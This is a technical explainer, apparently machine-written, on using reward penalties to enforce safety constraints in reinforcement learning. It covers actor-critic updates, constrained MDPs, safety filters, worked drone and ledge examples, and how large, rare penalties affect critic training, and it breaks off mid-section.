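# Reward shaping as an indirect way to enforce safety constraints in reinforcement learning

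## Learned controllers, rewards and safety constraints

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping means adding terms to that reward to steer the learning or speed it up. Engineers who want a learned controller to respect a safety limit often subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks the limit or comes close to breaking it. This method is simple and works with almost any algorithm, but it is indirect because the penalty changes which actions the agent learns to favor without blocking any of them.

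### A drone in a box

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a task in which a simulated quadrotor must follow a circle as accurately as it can while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5.

The state, $s$, is a list of numbers describing the drone's situation. In the quadrotor task, it holds the horizontal position, the height, the speed in each of those directions, the tilt and the rate of tilt, together with the next waypoint on the circle. The action, $a$, is the command that the controller sends, which here consists of two torques. After each action, the agent receives a reward, $r$. In the example of the drone in the box, the reward is one minus the drone's distance to the path in metres, regardless of whether the drone is inside the box. A drone exactly on the path therefore receives 1 per step.

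A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards and penalties count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) trains a policy for a small Crazyflie drone that makes 100 decisions a second. At that rate, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward or penalty one second ahead counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, and one five seconds ahead counts for less than 1%.

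Three further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if it first takes the action $a$ and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the drone approaches a bend and the value of its state is 40. If turning early has a value of 42 and flying straight on has a value of 37, their advantages are +2 and −3, respectively.

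### The actor and the critic

The agent has to estimate these values, so many modern algorithms train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy and chooses actions. The critic estimates the future reward from a state, or from a state and an action, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor.

The critic learns from its own later predictions. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm forms a training target

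$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

and adjusts the critic so that its estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. If the drone earned 0.9 on this step and the critic puts the next state and action at 40, the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.5. A critic that had predicted 42 was too hopeful, and training lowers its estimate. Repeated over many steps, this carries news of a reward, or of a penalty, backwards from the moment it occurred to the decisions that led there.

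There are two common ways to improve the actor. One family of algorithms follows the slope of the critic. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method of *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), asks how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and then shifts the actor's parameters $\varphi$ so that its action moves uphill:

$$\nabla_\varphi J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\varphi(s)}\; \nabla_\varphi \pi_\varphi(s)\big]$$

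The first factor is the critic's slope with respect to the action, and the second is the effect of the actor's parameters on that action. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) writes the same update as a loss for the actor, $-Q(s,\pi(s))$, whose gradient runs back through the critic into the actor. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses DDPG for a path-tracking problem much like the drone's, in which an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline. There the target comes from slowly moving copies of both networks, which move 0.5% of the way toward the current parameters at each update, and the agent explores by adding random noise to its actions. Since the update needs the critic's slope, DDPG works only with continuous actions, as OpenAI's teaching page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* notes.

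Two successors keep this principle. TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates in the target and updates the actor less often than the critics. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a stochastic policy and adds a bonus for keeping it random.

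The other family reinforces sampled actions by their advantage. The agent tries actions, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than the policy's average, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the gradient, with $\theta$ for the actor's parameters and $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage:

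$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big]$$

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses this almost unchanged. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band around 1. In both algorithms, the critic usually estimates only state values, with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, and serves as the baseline for the advantage. The actor learns only from actions the agent has tried and never uses the critic's slope.

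### What a safety constraint asks for

A safety constraint is a condition on states or actions that must hold no matter how much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. For example, the drone's height $z$ must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which means $z - 0.5 \ge 0$ and $1.5 - z \ge 0$. The walls of the box and the limits of the motors give similar inequalities. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the states that satisfy all such inequalities the constraint set.

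A drone can be inside the constraint set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Suppose it is half a metre from a wall of the box and can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The highest speed from which it can stop within a distance $d$ with braking $b$ is $\sqrt{2bd}$, here 2 metres per second. If it is moving towards the wall at 2.5 metres per second, it will leave the box whatever the controller does. Hobbs and colleagues work through this case for a vehicle that moves along a line, and they reserve the term "safe set" for states from which some controller can keep the system inside the constraint set for good. The largest such set is the viability kernel. Usage varies, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses "safe set" for what Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set. Because a state can satisfy the constraints when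 a violation is already unavoidable, a penalty given at the moment of violation may be for a mistake made half a second earlier.

Constraints also differ in how strictly they bind. Yun and colleagues write the strict version for every time step $k$ and every permitted starting state $x_0$:

$$x_k \in \mathcal{S}, \quad u_k \in \mathcal{U} \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action, $\mathcal{S}$ the allowed states and $\mathcal{U}$ the allowed actions. This is "never". Mestres and colleagues work with a weaker requirement, which caps the probability of leaving the allowed set $\mathcal{C}$ at any time in an episode that runs to step $T$:

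$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, one flight in a hundred may leave the box. Because this cap applies to the whole flight, it is much tighter than a 1% cap on each step. A ten-second flight at 100 decisions a second has 1,000 steps, and a drone with an independent 1% chance of leaving at each step would complete fewer than one flight in 20,000 inside the box.

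Most research on safe reinforcement learning starts from yet another version, the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward for the task and adds a separate cost $c$, for instance 1 for every step outside the box, with a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

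The formula limits only the average cost, so policies that meet the same budget can differ widely in how often they violate the constraint. Without discounting, a policy exactly meets a budget of five steps if it spends five steps outside on every flight, or if it stays inside on 99 flights and spends 500 steps outside on the hundredth. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) therefore warn in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes limit the expected cost without guaranteeing that any particular trajectory stays safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter variant, in which the total cost must stay within the budget with probability one. If that budget is zero, the policy must never go outside.

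A tight enough budget limits the probability of a violation. The probability that a flight contains at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is at most $\delta$, the probability is too. Mestres and colleagues use this argument, extend it to discounted costs, and point out that a policy can meet the cap on probability and still fail the condition on the expected cost. In their experiments, they still trained on the cumulative cost. The direct signal, which records only whether the whole episode stayed safe, tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse.

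### Where safety can enter

A designer can build safety into a learned controller through its reward, the actor's loss, a separate constraint in the optimisation, or a module between the policy and the machine.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use the simplest form of reward penalty in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, a comparison of 880 trained agents. SAC learns from stored samples, each of which holds an observation, the action, the reward $r$ and the next observation. When the agent has broken a constraint, they store $r + p$ in place of $r$, where $p$ is a negative number, and leave the rest of the sample unchanged. They add this penalty after the action has taken effect. Mestres and colleagues used a more detailed set of penalties for the PPO agent in their drone comparison. They penalised it for entering the safety margin around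 an obstacle or at the edge of the arena and for being on course to enter it within half a second, and gave it a final penalty for colliding or flying out of the arena.

A safety penalty can also be added to the actor's loss rather than to the reward. An actor that minimises $-Q(s,\pi(s))$ can minimise $-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa\, g(s,\pi(s))$ instead, where $g$ measures how unsafe the proposed action is and $\kappa$ is a weight. The penalty affects the actor's parameters without passing through the critic, but safety is still traded off against task performance because both are terms in the same sum.

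When the optimisation has a separate constraint, the cost is not part of the reward and usually has its own cost critic. At every update, Mestres and colleagues estimate one gradient for the task and one for the constraint. Of the steps that keep the estimated cost within its limit or bring it back there, they take the one closest to the step they would take for the task alone.

The last option leaves the policy free to propose what it likes and checks the proposal before the machine carries it out. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one close to it. In the version that Hamilton and colleagues test, it solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

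$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to the safety conditions in state } s$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action and $a_{\text{exec}}$ the one that the machine carries out. A fallback controller, also called a backup policy, is a trusted and usually cautious controller that takes over entirely when the proposed action would carry the system out of the safe set. The drone's fallback might simply brake and hover. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback at work in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

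Many authors call both arrangements safety filters. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a filter as a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a scheme for overriding the actions that fail. They note that switching to a fallback at the last moment restricts the policy least but can make the machine jerk back and forth when the policy keeps steering towards the boundary, while making the smallest sufficient correction gives smoother motion. Yun and colleagues build such a correction into the policy as its final layer, so that training takes it into account. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), by contrast, the filter alone keeps the agent inside the safe set, and the learning algorithm optimises only for the task.

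Of these options, only the constraint in the optimisation and the module in front of the machine impose the requirement directly. In a constrained problem, no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the constraint's limit, although some algorithms search for the solution using a penalty whose weight changes during training. A filter or a fallback controller goes further and enforces the requirement on each action, provided that its model of the machine is right. A penalty in the reward, or a term in the actor's loss, influences behaviour only indirectly, and enough reward can outweigh it. If cutting a corner outside the box gains the drone 8 units of return and incurs a penalty of 5, the best policy cuts the corner. A penalty of 20 makes staying inside the better choice, but the drone does so only once the critic has learned to expect the penalty and the actor has changed its behaviour in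 response. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, credits reward shaping with reducing the risk of violations after training, but finds no safety guarantee during learning even for constrained Markov decision processes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) similarly concludes that penalties for a filter's corrections encourage safety but do not enforce it while the agent is learning.

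### Two senses of "reward shaping"

The literature uses "reward shaping" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which *ROSARL* (2023) traces to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999, shaping adds terms to the reward that help the agent learn the same optimal policy faster. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state and provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For the drone, $\Phi$ could rise as it nears its next waypoint, which would guide it at every step without changing the task.

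In the broad sense, any term added to the reward counts as reward shaping. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) uses the phrase for steering an agent away from undesired areas through its reward, and Hamilton and colleagues extend it to constrained Markov decision processes. Safety penalties are reward shaping only in this broad sense. Under the drone's original reward, the shortcut outside the box is optimal wherever it tracks the path more closely, and a term that left the optimal policy unchanged would leave the shortcut optimal too. The penalty has to change which policy is best, so its size matters, whereas the size of a potential-based term in theory does not.

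## How a reward term reaches the critic and the actor

To follow a penalty through the agent's learning, let $h \ge 0$ measure how badly a step breaks the constraint, in the simplest case 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight $w$ sets how much this counts against the task reward. The agent then trains on the shaped reward $\tilde r = r - w\,h$, and the critic's training target becomes

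$$y = r - w\,h + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The drone step with a reward of 0.9 and a next value of 40 had a target of 40.5. If the same step takes the drone out of the box and incurs a penalty of 5, the target is 35.5, and training lowers the critic's estimate for that state and action towards 35.5.

In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, the reward appears only in the critic's target. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, write out both of SAC's updates. The critic's target contains the reward, while the actor's gradient contains only the critic's estimate and the term that keeps the policy random. A penalty can therefore reach the actor only through the critic. In PPO and A2C, a penalty can also reach the actor directly, because the advantage estimates contain the sampled rewards.

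### The ledge and the detour

Suppose an agent can take two routes from a start state to a goal worth 10. The ledge route reaches the goal on the second step and the detour on the third. The last step along the ledge breaks the constraint with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a gust of wind, and a violation costs $P$. The agent reaches the goal and collects the 10 either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two routes have these values at the start:

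$$\text{ledge: } 0.9\,(10 - 0.2P) = 9 - 0.18P \qquad\quad \text{detour: } 0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$$

Without a penalty, the ledge is better by 0.9. It stops being the better route at $P = 5$, where both routes are worth 8.1. In a real task nobody knows the switching point in advance, and choosing a large enough penalty is a separate problem.

### Task value minus penalty value

The ledge's value is its task value, 9, minus $P$ times 0.18, the discounted probability of a violation. The same split holds for any policy $\pi$, as long as the policy stays fixed, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

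$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - w\,h_t)\Big] = Q_r^\pi(s,a) - w\, Q_h^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q_r$ is the value of the task reward alone and $Q_h$ is the expected discounted sum of future violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) derives this split for penalties on a safety filter's corrections, but the derivation does not depend on what the penalty is for. Some algorithms train a separate cost critic for $Q_h$ (see the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but an ordinary critic learns the difference as one number.

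The split does not hold for the best achievable values, because the policy that earns the most reward need not be the one that breaks the fewest constraints. With $P = 10$, the best task value from the start is 9, by the ledge, and the lowest possible penalty value is 0, by the detour. The difference is 9, but the best shaped value is 8.1. The split also holds only approximately for trained critics. TD3 and SAC take the lower of two estimates, which is not a linear operation, and SAC adds a third component for the policy's future randomness.

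Markgraf and colleagues put the decomposed value into both kinds of actor update. For an actor that follows the critic's slope, the result is

$$\nabla_\varphi J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a\big(Q_r(s,a) - w\,Q_h(s,a)\big)\big|_{a=\pi_\varphi(s)}\; \nabla_\varphi \pi_\varphi(s)\Big]$$

and for an actor that reinforces sampled actions by their advantage, it is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(\hat A_{r,t} - w\,\hat A_{h,t}\big)\Big]$$

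In both formulas, the penalty affects the actor only through differences between actions. If every action in a state leads to the same expected penalty, the slope of $Q_h$ and the advantage are both zero there, so the penalty has no effect on the actor in that state, however large it is. This is the case on the ledge, where the agent can only continue. The penalty can therefore change behavior only at the start, one step before any violation occurs.

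### Why the actor changes late

Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 10 after the critic has learned the task. A one-step backup updates each state's value using its reward and the current estimate of the next state's value. The first sweep of backups lowers the ledge state's value from 10 to 8, which is the 10 for reaching the goal minus the expected penalty of 2. The start state's value stays at 9 in that sweep because it is computed from the ledge's old value of 10. The second sweep lowers it to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

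| | Ledge state | Start, by the ledge | Start, by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| After the first sweep | 8 | 9 | 8.1 |
| After the second sweep | 8 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

After the first sweep, the critic has the right value for the ledge, but an actor that relies on the critic still chooses the ledge over the detour. In practice the delay is longer, because each update moves a critic only part of the way to its target. If every sweep closes a tenth of the gap, the ledge state's value falls halfway to its target within 7 sweeps, but the value of choosing the ledge at the start takes 17 sweeps to drop below 8.1. With one sweep per trip, the agent would walk the ledge 17 times before then and break the constraint three or four times on average. DDPG, TD3 and SAC also compute their targets from slowly moving copies of the networks, which delays the change further.

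The delay grows with the distance between a mistake and its consequence. If a drone makes 100 decisions a second and a mistake makes a crash unavoidable half a second later, the mistake comes 50 steps before the penalty. One-step backups need about 50 sweeps to carry the penalty back to that decision, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to 61% of its original size. The change eventually arrives, at least in simple cases. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) prove in *Soft Actor-Critic* that, for a finite set of actions, repeated backups converge to the true values of a fixed policy from any starting estimate.

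PPO and A2C can react sooner. According to Markgraf and colleagues, their most common advantage estimate is generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's surprises over the rest of the episode:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the sum extends. Suppose $\lambda = 0.95$ and the critic is the same outdated one, which values the ledge state at 10 and the start at 9. On a trip with a violation, the last step earns 10 − 10 = 0 instead of the 10 the critic predicted, a surprise of −10. The choice of the ledge, one step earlier, therefore receives an advantage of 0.9 × 0.95 × (−10) = −8.55. Trips without a violation give that choice an advantage of 0, so its average over many trips is −1.71. The detour's advantage is higher, at 8.1 − 9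 = −0.9, so the actor starts to shift towards the detour before the critic has changed. These advantage estimates are noisy, because four trips out of five carry no sign of the penalty and the fifth greatly overstates it. With $\lambda = 0$, the penalty directly affects only the advantage of the step on which the violation occurs, and it affects the choice at the start only after the critic has changed.

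### A penalty in the actor's loss

A designer can avoid the delay by putting the penalty for unsafe proposals, $\kappa\, g(s,\pi(s))$, in the actor's loss instead. The penalty's gradient changes the actor in the next update, even if the critic has learned nothing about safety.

Such a term, however, measures only the current step. At the start of the example, neither the step towards the ledge nor the first step of the detour breaks the constraint, so $g$ is zero for both and the term penalises neither. On the ledge $g$ is positive, but the agent has no other way to go. It will therefore keep choosing the ledge for any $\kappa$, whereas a reward penalty of more than 5 eventually makes it take the detour. Markgraf and colleagues likewise call the effect of a loss term "myopic" and note that a reward penalty enters the value estimate along with its long-term consequences.

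Foresight can still come from outside the critic. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024) trained a hospital robot with TD3 and added to the actor's loss the squared difference between the actor's command and that of a conventional motion planner. They left the critic's target unchanged, so the critic still predicted only the task reward, though for a policy that the planner had influenced. If a planner detects the danger of the ledge and recommends the detour, this kind of term works at the start too, but its foresight is only as good as the planner's. Goldsztejn and Brafman report faster and better learning than with plain reinforcement learning, but they also filled the agent's initial memory with the planner's drives, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the loss term alone.

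Markgraf and colleagues compared the two kinds of term more directly, on four simulated tasks in which a safety filter corrected the actions of a TD3 agent. One version added the squared size of the correction to the actor's loss. Another trained a second critic to predict the discounted sum of future corrections and subtracted its estimate from the task value, which by the decomposition works much like a penalty in the reward. The critic version did better at balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor and managing a building's energy use, while the loss term did better at avoiding obstacles. They attribute this difference to where the best safe action lies. A loss term falls to zero as soon as the proposed action is safe, so it can push an action to the boundary of the safe set but no further. This is enough when the best path runs close to an obstacle. When the best action lies well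 inside the safe set, as it usually does in balancing, only the critic's long-term estimate can lead the actor there. These results use the best of four weights for each method, with seven training runs each.

On the pendulum, large weights on a reward penalty could reduce performance considerably, but the weight on a loss term hardly affected it. A loss term never enters the critic's training target, so a large weight cannot make that target harder to learn.

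### What large, rare penalties do to the critic

Most critics minimise the squared difference between their estimate and the target. Suppose 1% of the samples in the agent's memory have an error of 100, because they contain a large penalty that the critic did not predict, and the rest have an error of 1. The average squared error is 0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × 1² = 100.99, and the rare samples account for 99% of it.

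The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, as *Start Classifying* (2026) explains for critics of language models. In the example, the rare 1% of samples therefore account for about half of the total gradient magnitude. Their effect is also uneven, because more than half of random batches of 64 samples contain no large error. When a batch contains one, that sample's gradient is larger than those of the other 63 combined, and it can shift the critic's estimates in many unrelated states because they share a network.

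This problem remains even if the critic's estimates are perfect, because some of the error is due to chance. With a penalty of 10, the last ledge step yields 10 on four trips out of five and 0 on the fifth, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. If violations become a hundred times rarer and the penalty a hundred times larger, a penalty of 1,000 occurs with probability 0.002. The mean is still 8, and the ledge is still worth 7.2 from the start. But the standard deviation rises to almost 45, and estimating the mean with a standard error of 1 takes about 2,000 trips instead of 16.

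*EasyPPO* (2026) analyses the same effect in language models trained with PPO, where the return for one prompt can vary from answer to answer. As the critic's predictions improve, this variation can come to dominate its gradients and give the noisiest prompts the most influence. Dividing the critic's loss by the standard deviation of the return balanced the contributions of different prompts in tests with Qwen3.5-9B. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained optimisation, similarly notes that the large weights safety penalties often need can increase the variance of the gradient and make the policy overly cautious.

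As the policy improves, violations become rare, and new, safe samples gradually fill the memory from which the critic learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes how a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe can then forget earlier failures and begin to rate dangerous states as safe. As a remedy, the algorithm stores unsafe samples in a separate memory and keeps replaying them even when new violations have become rare.

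Replaying violations more often than they occur biases a critic of the shaped reward if violations are partly random. Suppose a fifth of real ledge steps are violations, but half of the replayed ones are. With a penalty of 10, the critic then learns a value of 5 for the ledge state instead of 8. The preference flips at a penalty of only 2, so the agent can avoid the ledge even when the true values favor it. Giving each replayed violation a correspondingly smaller weight in the loss would remove this bias.

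### Cliffs in the value function

A penalty often creates a sharp drop in the value function. The return is high up to a certain speed or distance, then falls by the full penalty just beyond it. Neural networks fit such jumps poorly and tend to smooth them into slopes.

Some smoothing in the critic helps an actor that follows the critic's slope. If the critic represented a fixed, all-or-nothing penalty exactly, it would be flat on both sides of the safety limit, and the penalty would not steer the actor away until it reached the limit. A smoothed critic starts to slope before the limit, so it steers the actor away earlier. But it also undervalues safe actions near the limit and overvalues unsafe ones just past it, which matters most when the best safe behavior lies close to the limit.

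*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) measured the smoothing on a simulated racing car at one-tenth scale. The reward was the car's speed minus a penalty for each collision that grew with impact speed. Standard training also ends the episode at a collision, so the critic's target leaves out everything the car could have earned afterwards. In these experiments, an automatic controller freed the car within seconds and driving resumed, so the omission acted as a "hidden collision penalty" on top of the one in the reward. In the ledge example, if a violation ended the episode before the agent collected its 10, the ledge would be worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 from the start, the same as with an explicit penalty of 10.

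Honda and colleagues then compared the critics' estimates with the actual returns from 3,456 simulated drives. When collisions ended the episode, the return fell to almost zero just before impact, and the critic's estimates missed the drop. When the target included rewards after the recovery, discounted for the lost time, the return fell by only about a third, and the estimates followed it much more closely.

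Cars trained on the gentler target also crashed less. On the three simulated courses, 3%, 30% and 33% of their test drives ended in a collision, compared with 70%, 87% and 73% for the standard target. The smaller drop does not explain all of the improvement, because the better version also subtracted a running average from every reward to steady the critic. Without that step, it crashed in 50% to 97% of drives. A variant that treated recovery as instantaneous penalized collisions too little and crashed in every test drive.

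These results all come from an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead and uses its critic only to evaluate the end of the plan. When Honda and colleagues applied the gentler target to SAC, the average return rose on two courses but fell from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. They note that SAC trains its actor directly on the critic's gradient, but they do not determine what caused the drop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, found a worse distortion in a small control problem with a known exact solution. When they added the constraint to the cost as a collision penalty, they had to divide the critic's estimates by 20 to fit them on the same plot as the true values, and the resulting actions were unstable. Their method trains one network to predict the cost of the task and another to predict the worst future violation.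 It combines the two by taking a maximum instead of a sum, which removes the jump. Its values and actions stayed close to the exact solution. However, the comparison covers only one trajectory. The method also trains its critics to satisfy a differential equation, which makes jumps especially troublesome, so ordinary critics may be less affected.

### Rescaling rewards and values

Dividing every reward by 100 shrinks large penalties but does not correct the imbalance they cause in the loss. Errors of 100 and 1 become errors of 1 and 0.01, so the rare samples with large errors still supply 99% of the squared loss. The smaller values may still suit the network and its learning rate better.

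In SAC, rescaling the rewards also changes the learned behavior. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the weight on randomness and the scale of the reward are interchangeable, so smaller rewards make the policy more random unless the designer lowers that weight too. Their actor aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. With a penalty of 10, the ledge has a Q-value of 7.2 and the detour 8.1, so the actor takes the detour 71% of the time. If the designer divides all rewards by ten, that share falls to 52%, and the agent walks the ledge on almost half of its trips.

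Scaling rewards can help when the factor differs between tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) deals with language models that should abstain from a question unless they are confident enough to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, the penalty for a wrong answer must be $p/(1-p)$ for answering and abstaining to have the same expected reward at confidence $p$. This penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 99 for a target of 99%, so questions with high targets can dominate the policy gradient and destabilise training. Multiplying all rewards for a given target by $1-p$ keeps the penalty below 1. The best decision for each question stays the same because the factor applies to both right and wrong answers, whereas shrinking only the penalty would change that decision.

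Normalisation can also take place inside the critic. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared three reward scales with and without PopArt, a method that keeps the critic's targets at a standard scale, and found that PopArt's benefit depended on whether rewards were scaled up or down. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead normalised the signals within the network. On a simulated peg-insertion task, the critic failed almost completely without this normalisation but learned about equally well with either of two kinds. The experiment varied the size of the learned corrections to a robot's actions, so it shows how sensitive critics are to scale in general but does not test safety penalties.

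A more basic remedy is to replace the squared loss. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average absolute error of a critic's predictions is a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy than the average squared error. But training a safety critic to minimise the absolute error on each sample would be a mistake, because that loss leads to the median. Four trips in five go well, so the median outcome of the last ledge step is 10 for any penalty, and the penalty would have no effect on the critic's estimate. Methods that protect a critic from outliers need similar care. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023), a robust critic handled rare extreme rewards that caused very large errors in an ordinary one. In a safety problem, however, the extreme values may be the violations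 that are most important for the critic to learn from.

Ayoub and colleagues recommend cross-entropy losses, which outperformed the squared loss in their experiments with simple linear critics. Neural critics can use such a loss if they predict a probability distribution over a fixed grid of values and take its mean as their estimate. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how two recent algorithms, SimbaV2 and BRC, do this. The gradient at the critic's output then depends on differences between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a single huge penalty can no longer dominate a batch. But the designer has to choose the grid with the penalty in mind. If the grid ends at −100, the critic cannot distinguish a state worth −500 from one worth −100. If it runs from −1,000 to 1,000 in 101 steps, neighboring values are 20 apart, and the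 critic must express the difference of 0.9 between the ledge and the detour through very small shifts in probability.

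## Fixed penalties for constraint violations

The simplest safety penalty is a number that the designer chooses before training and never changes. The designer has to decide what triggers the penalty, how it depends on the violation, and how large it must be.

### Four ways to charge for a violation

Suppose part of the circle that the drone follows lies half a metre outside the box. The drone's reward is one minus its distance to the path, so a step spent $x$ metres outside earns $x$ more than a step at the wall, up to 0.5. With a constant penalty of 0.3 per step outside, the drone still flies all the way out to the path, where it earns 0.2 more per step than at the wall. The penalty is the same at any distance outside the box, so it gives the agent no reason to keep a violation small. With a penalty of 0.6, the drone stays inside.

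The penalty can instead grow with the severity of the violation, scaled by a fixed weight $w$. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes this as a common choice and warns that it does not guarantee an optimal policy free of violations. Whether the penalty prevents violations depends partly on its shape. A linear penalty, $wx$, keeps the drone inside once $w$ exceeds 1. With a quadratic penalty, the drone gains $x - wx^2$, which is largest at $x = 1/(2w)$. It flies 5 centimetres outside with a weight of 10 and 5 millimetres outside with a weight of 100, and no finite weight keeps it fully inside. According to *CSPO*, smooth penalties on a policy's total cost, such as squares, typically reproduce the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink at the constraint limit can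 do so at a finite weight.

A designer can also replace the reward of the violating step instead of subtracting from it. In the ledge example, the agent collected 10 for reaching the goal even when it broke the constraint on the way, so the penalty had to exceed 5. If a violation replaces the 10 with $-P$, the ledge is worth

$$0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 - 0.2P) = 7.2 - 0.18P$$

at the start. This is less than the detour's 8.1 even if $P$ is zero. Replacement works so well here because the violation and the tempting reward fall on the same step. It leaves the rewards of all other steps untouched.

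Ending the episode at a violation also removes all later rewards, so its effect depends on what those rewards would have been. If the drone earns 0.9 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its future rewards total 90, and a crash that ends the episode loses all of them. If the designer drops the constant 1 from the reward and uses only minus the distance, the same flight earns −0.1 per step, for a total of −10, and a crash avoids that loss. Shifting every reward by a constant does not change the ranking of flights that never end, but it can turn the end of an episode from a loss into a gain.

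### When the best policy is a safe one

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when a constant penalty on failure is large enough to enforce a safety constraint. The paper considers deterministic systems, in which the state and action fully determine the next state. Failure means entering a forbidden state, which ends the episode.

One analysis starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure. Outside it, the agent will fail whatever it does, though it may collect rewards until then.

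In the constrained task, the agent seeks the highest return among controllers that never fail when they start inside the kernel. The penalised task drops this restriction and subtracts a penalty $p$ at the moment of failure. The two tasks have the same solutions if leaving the kernel always looks worse than staying in it. A sufficient condition compares the most attractive way of leaving with the least attractive way of staying:

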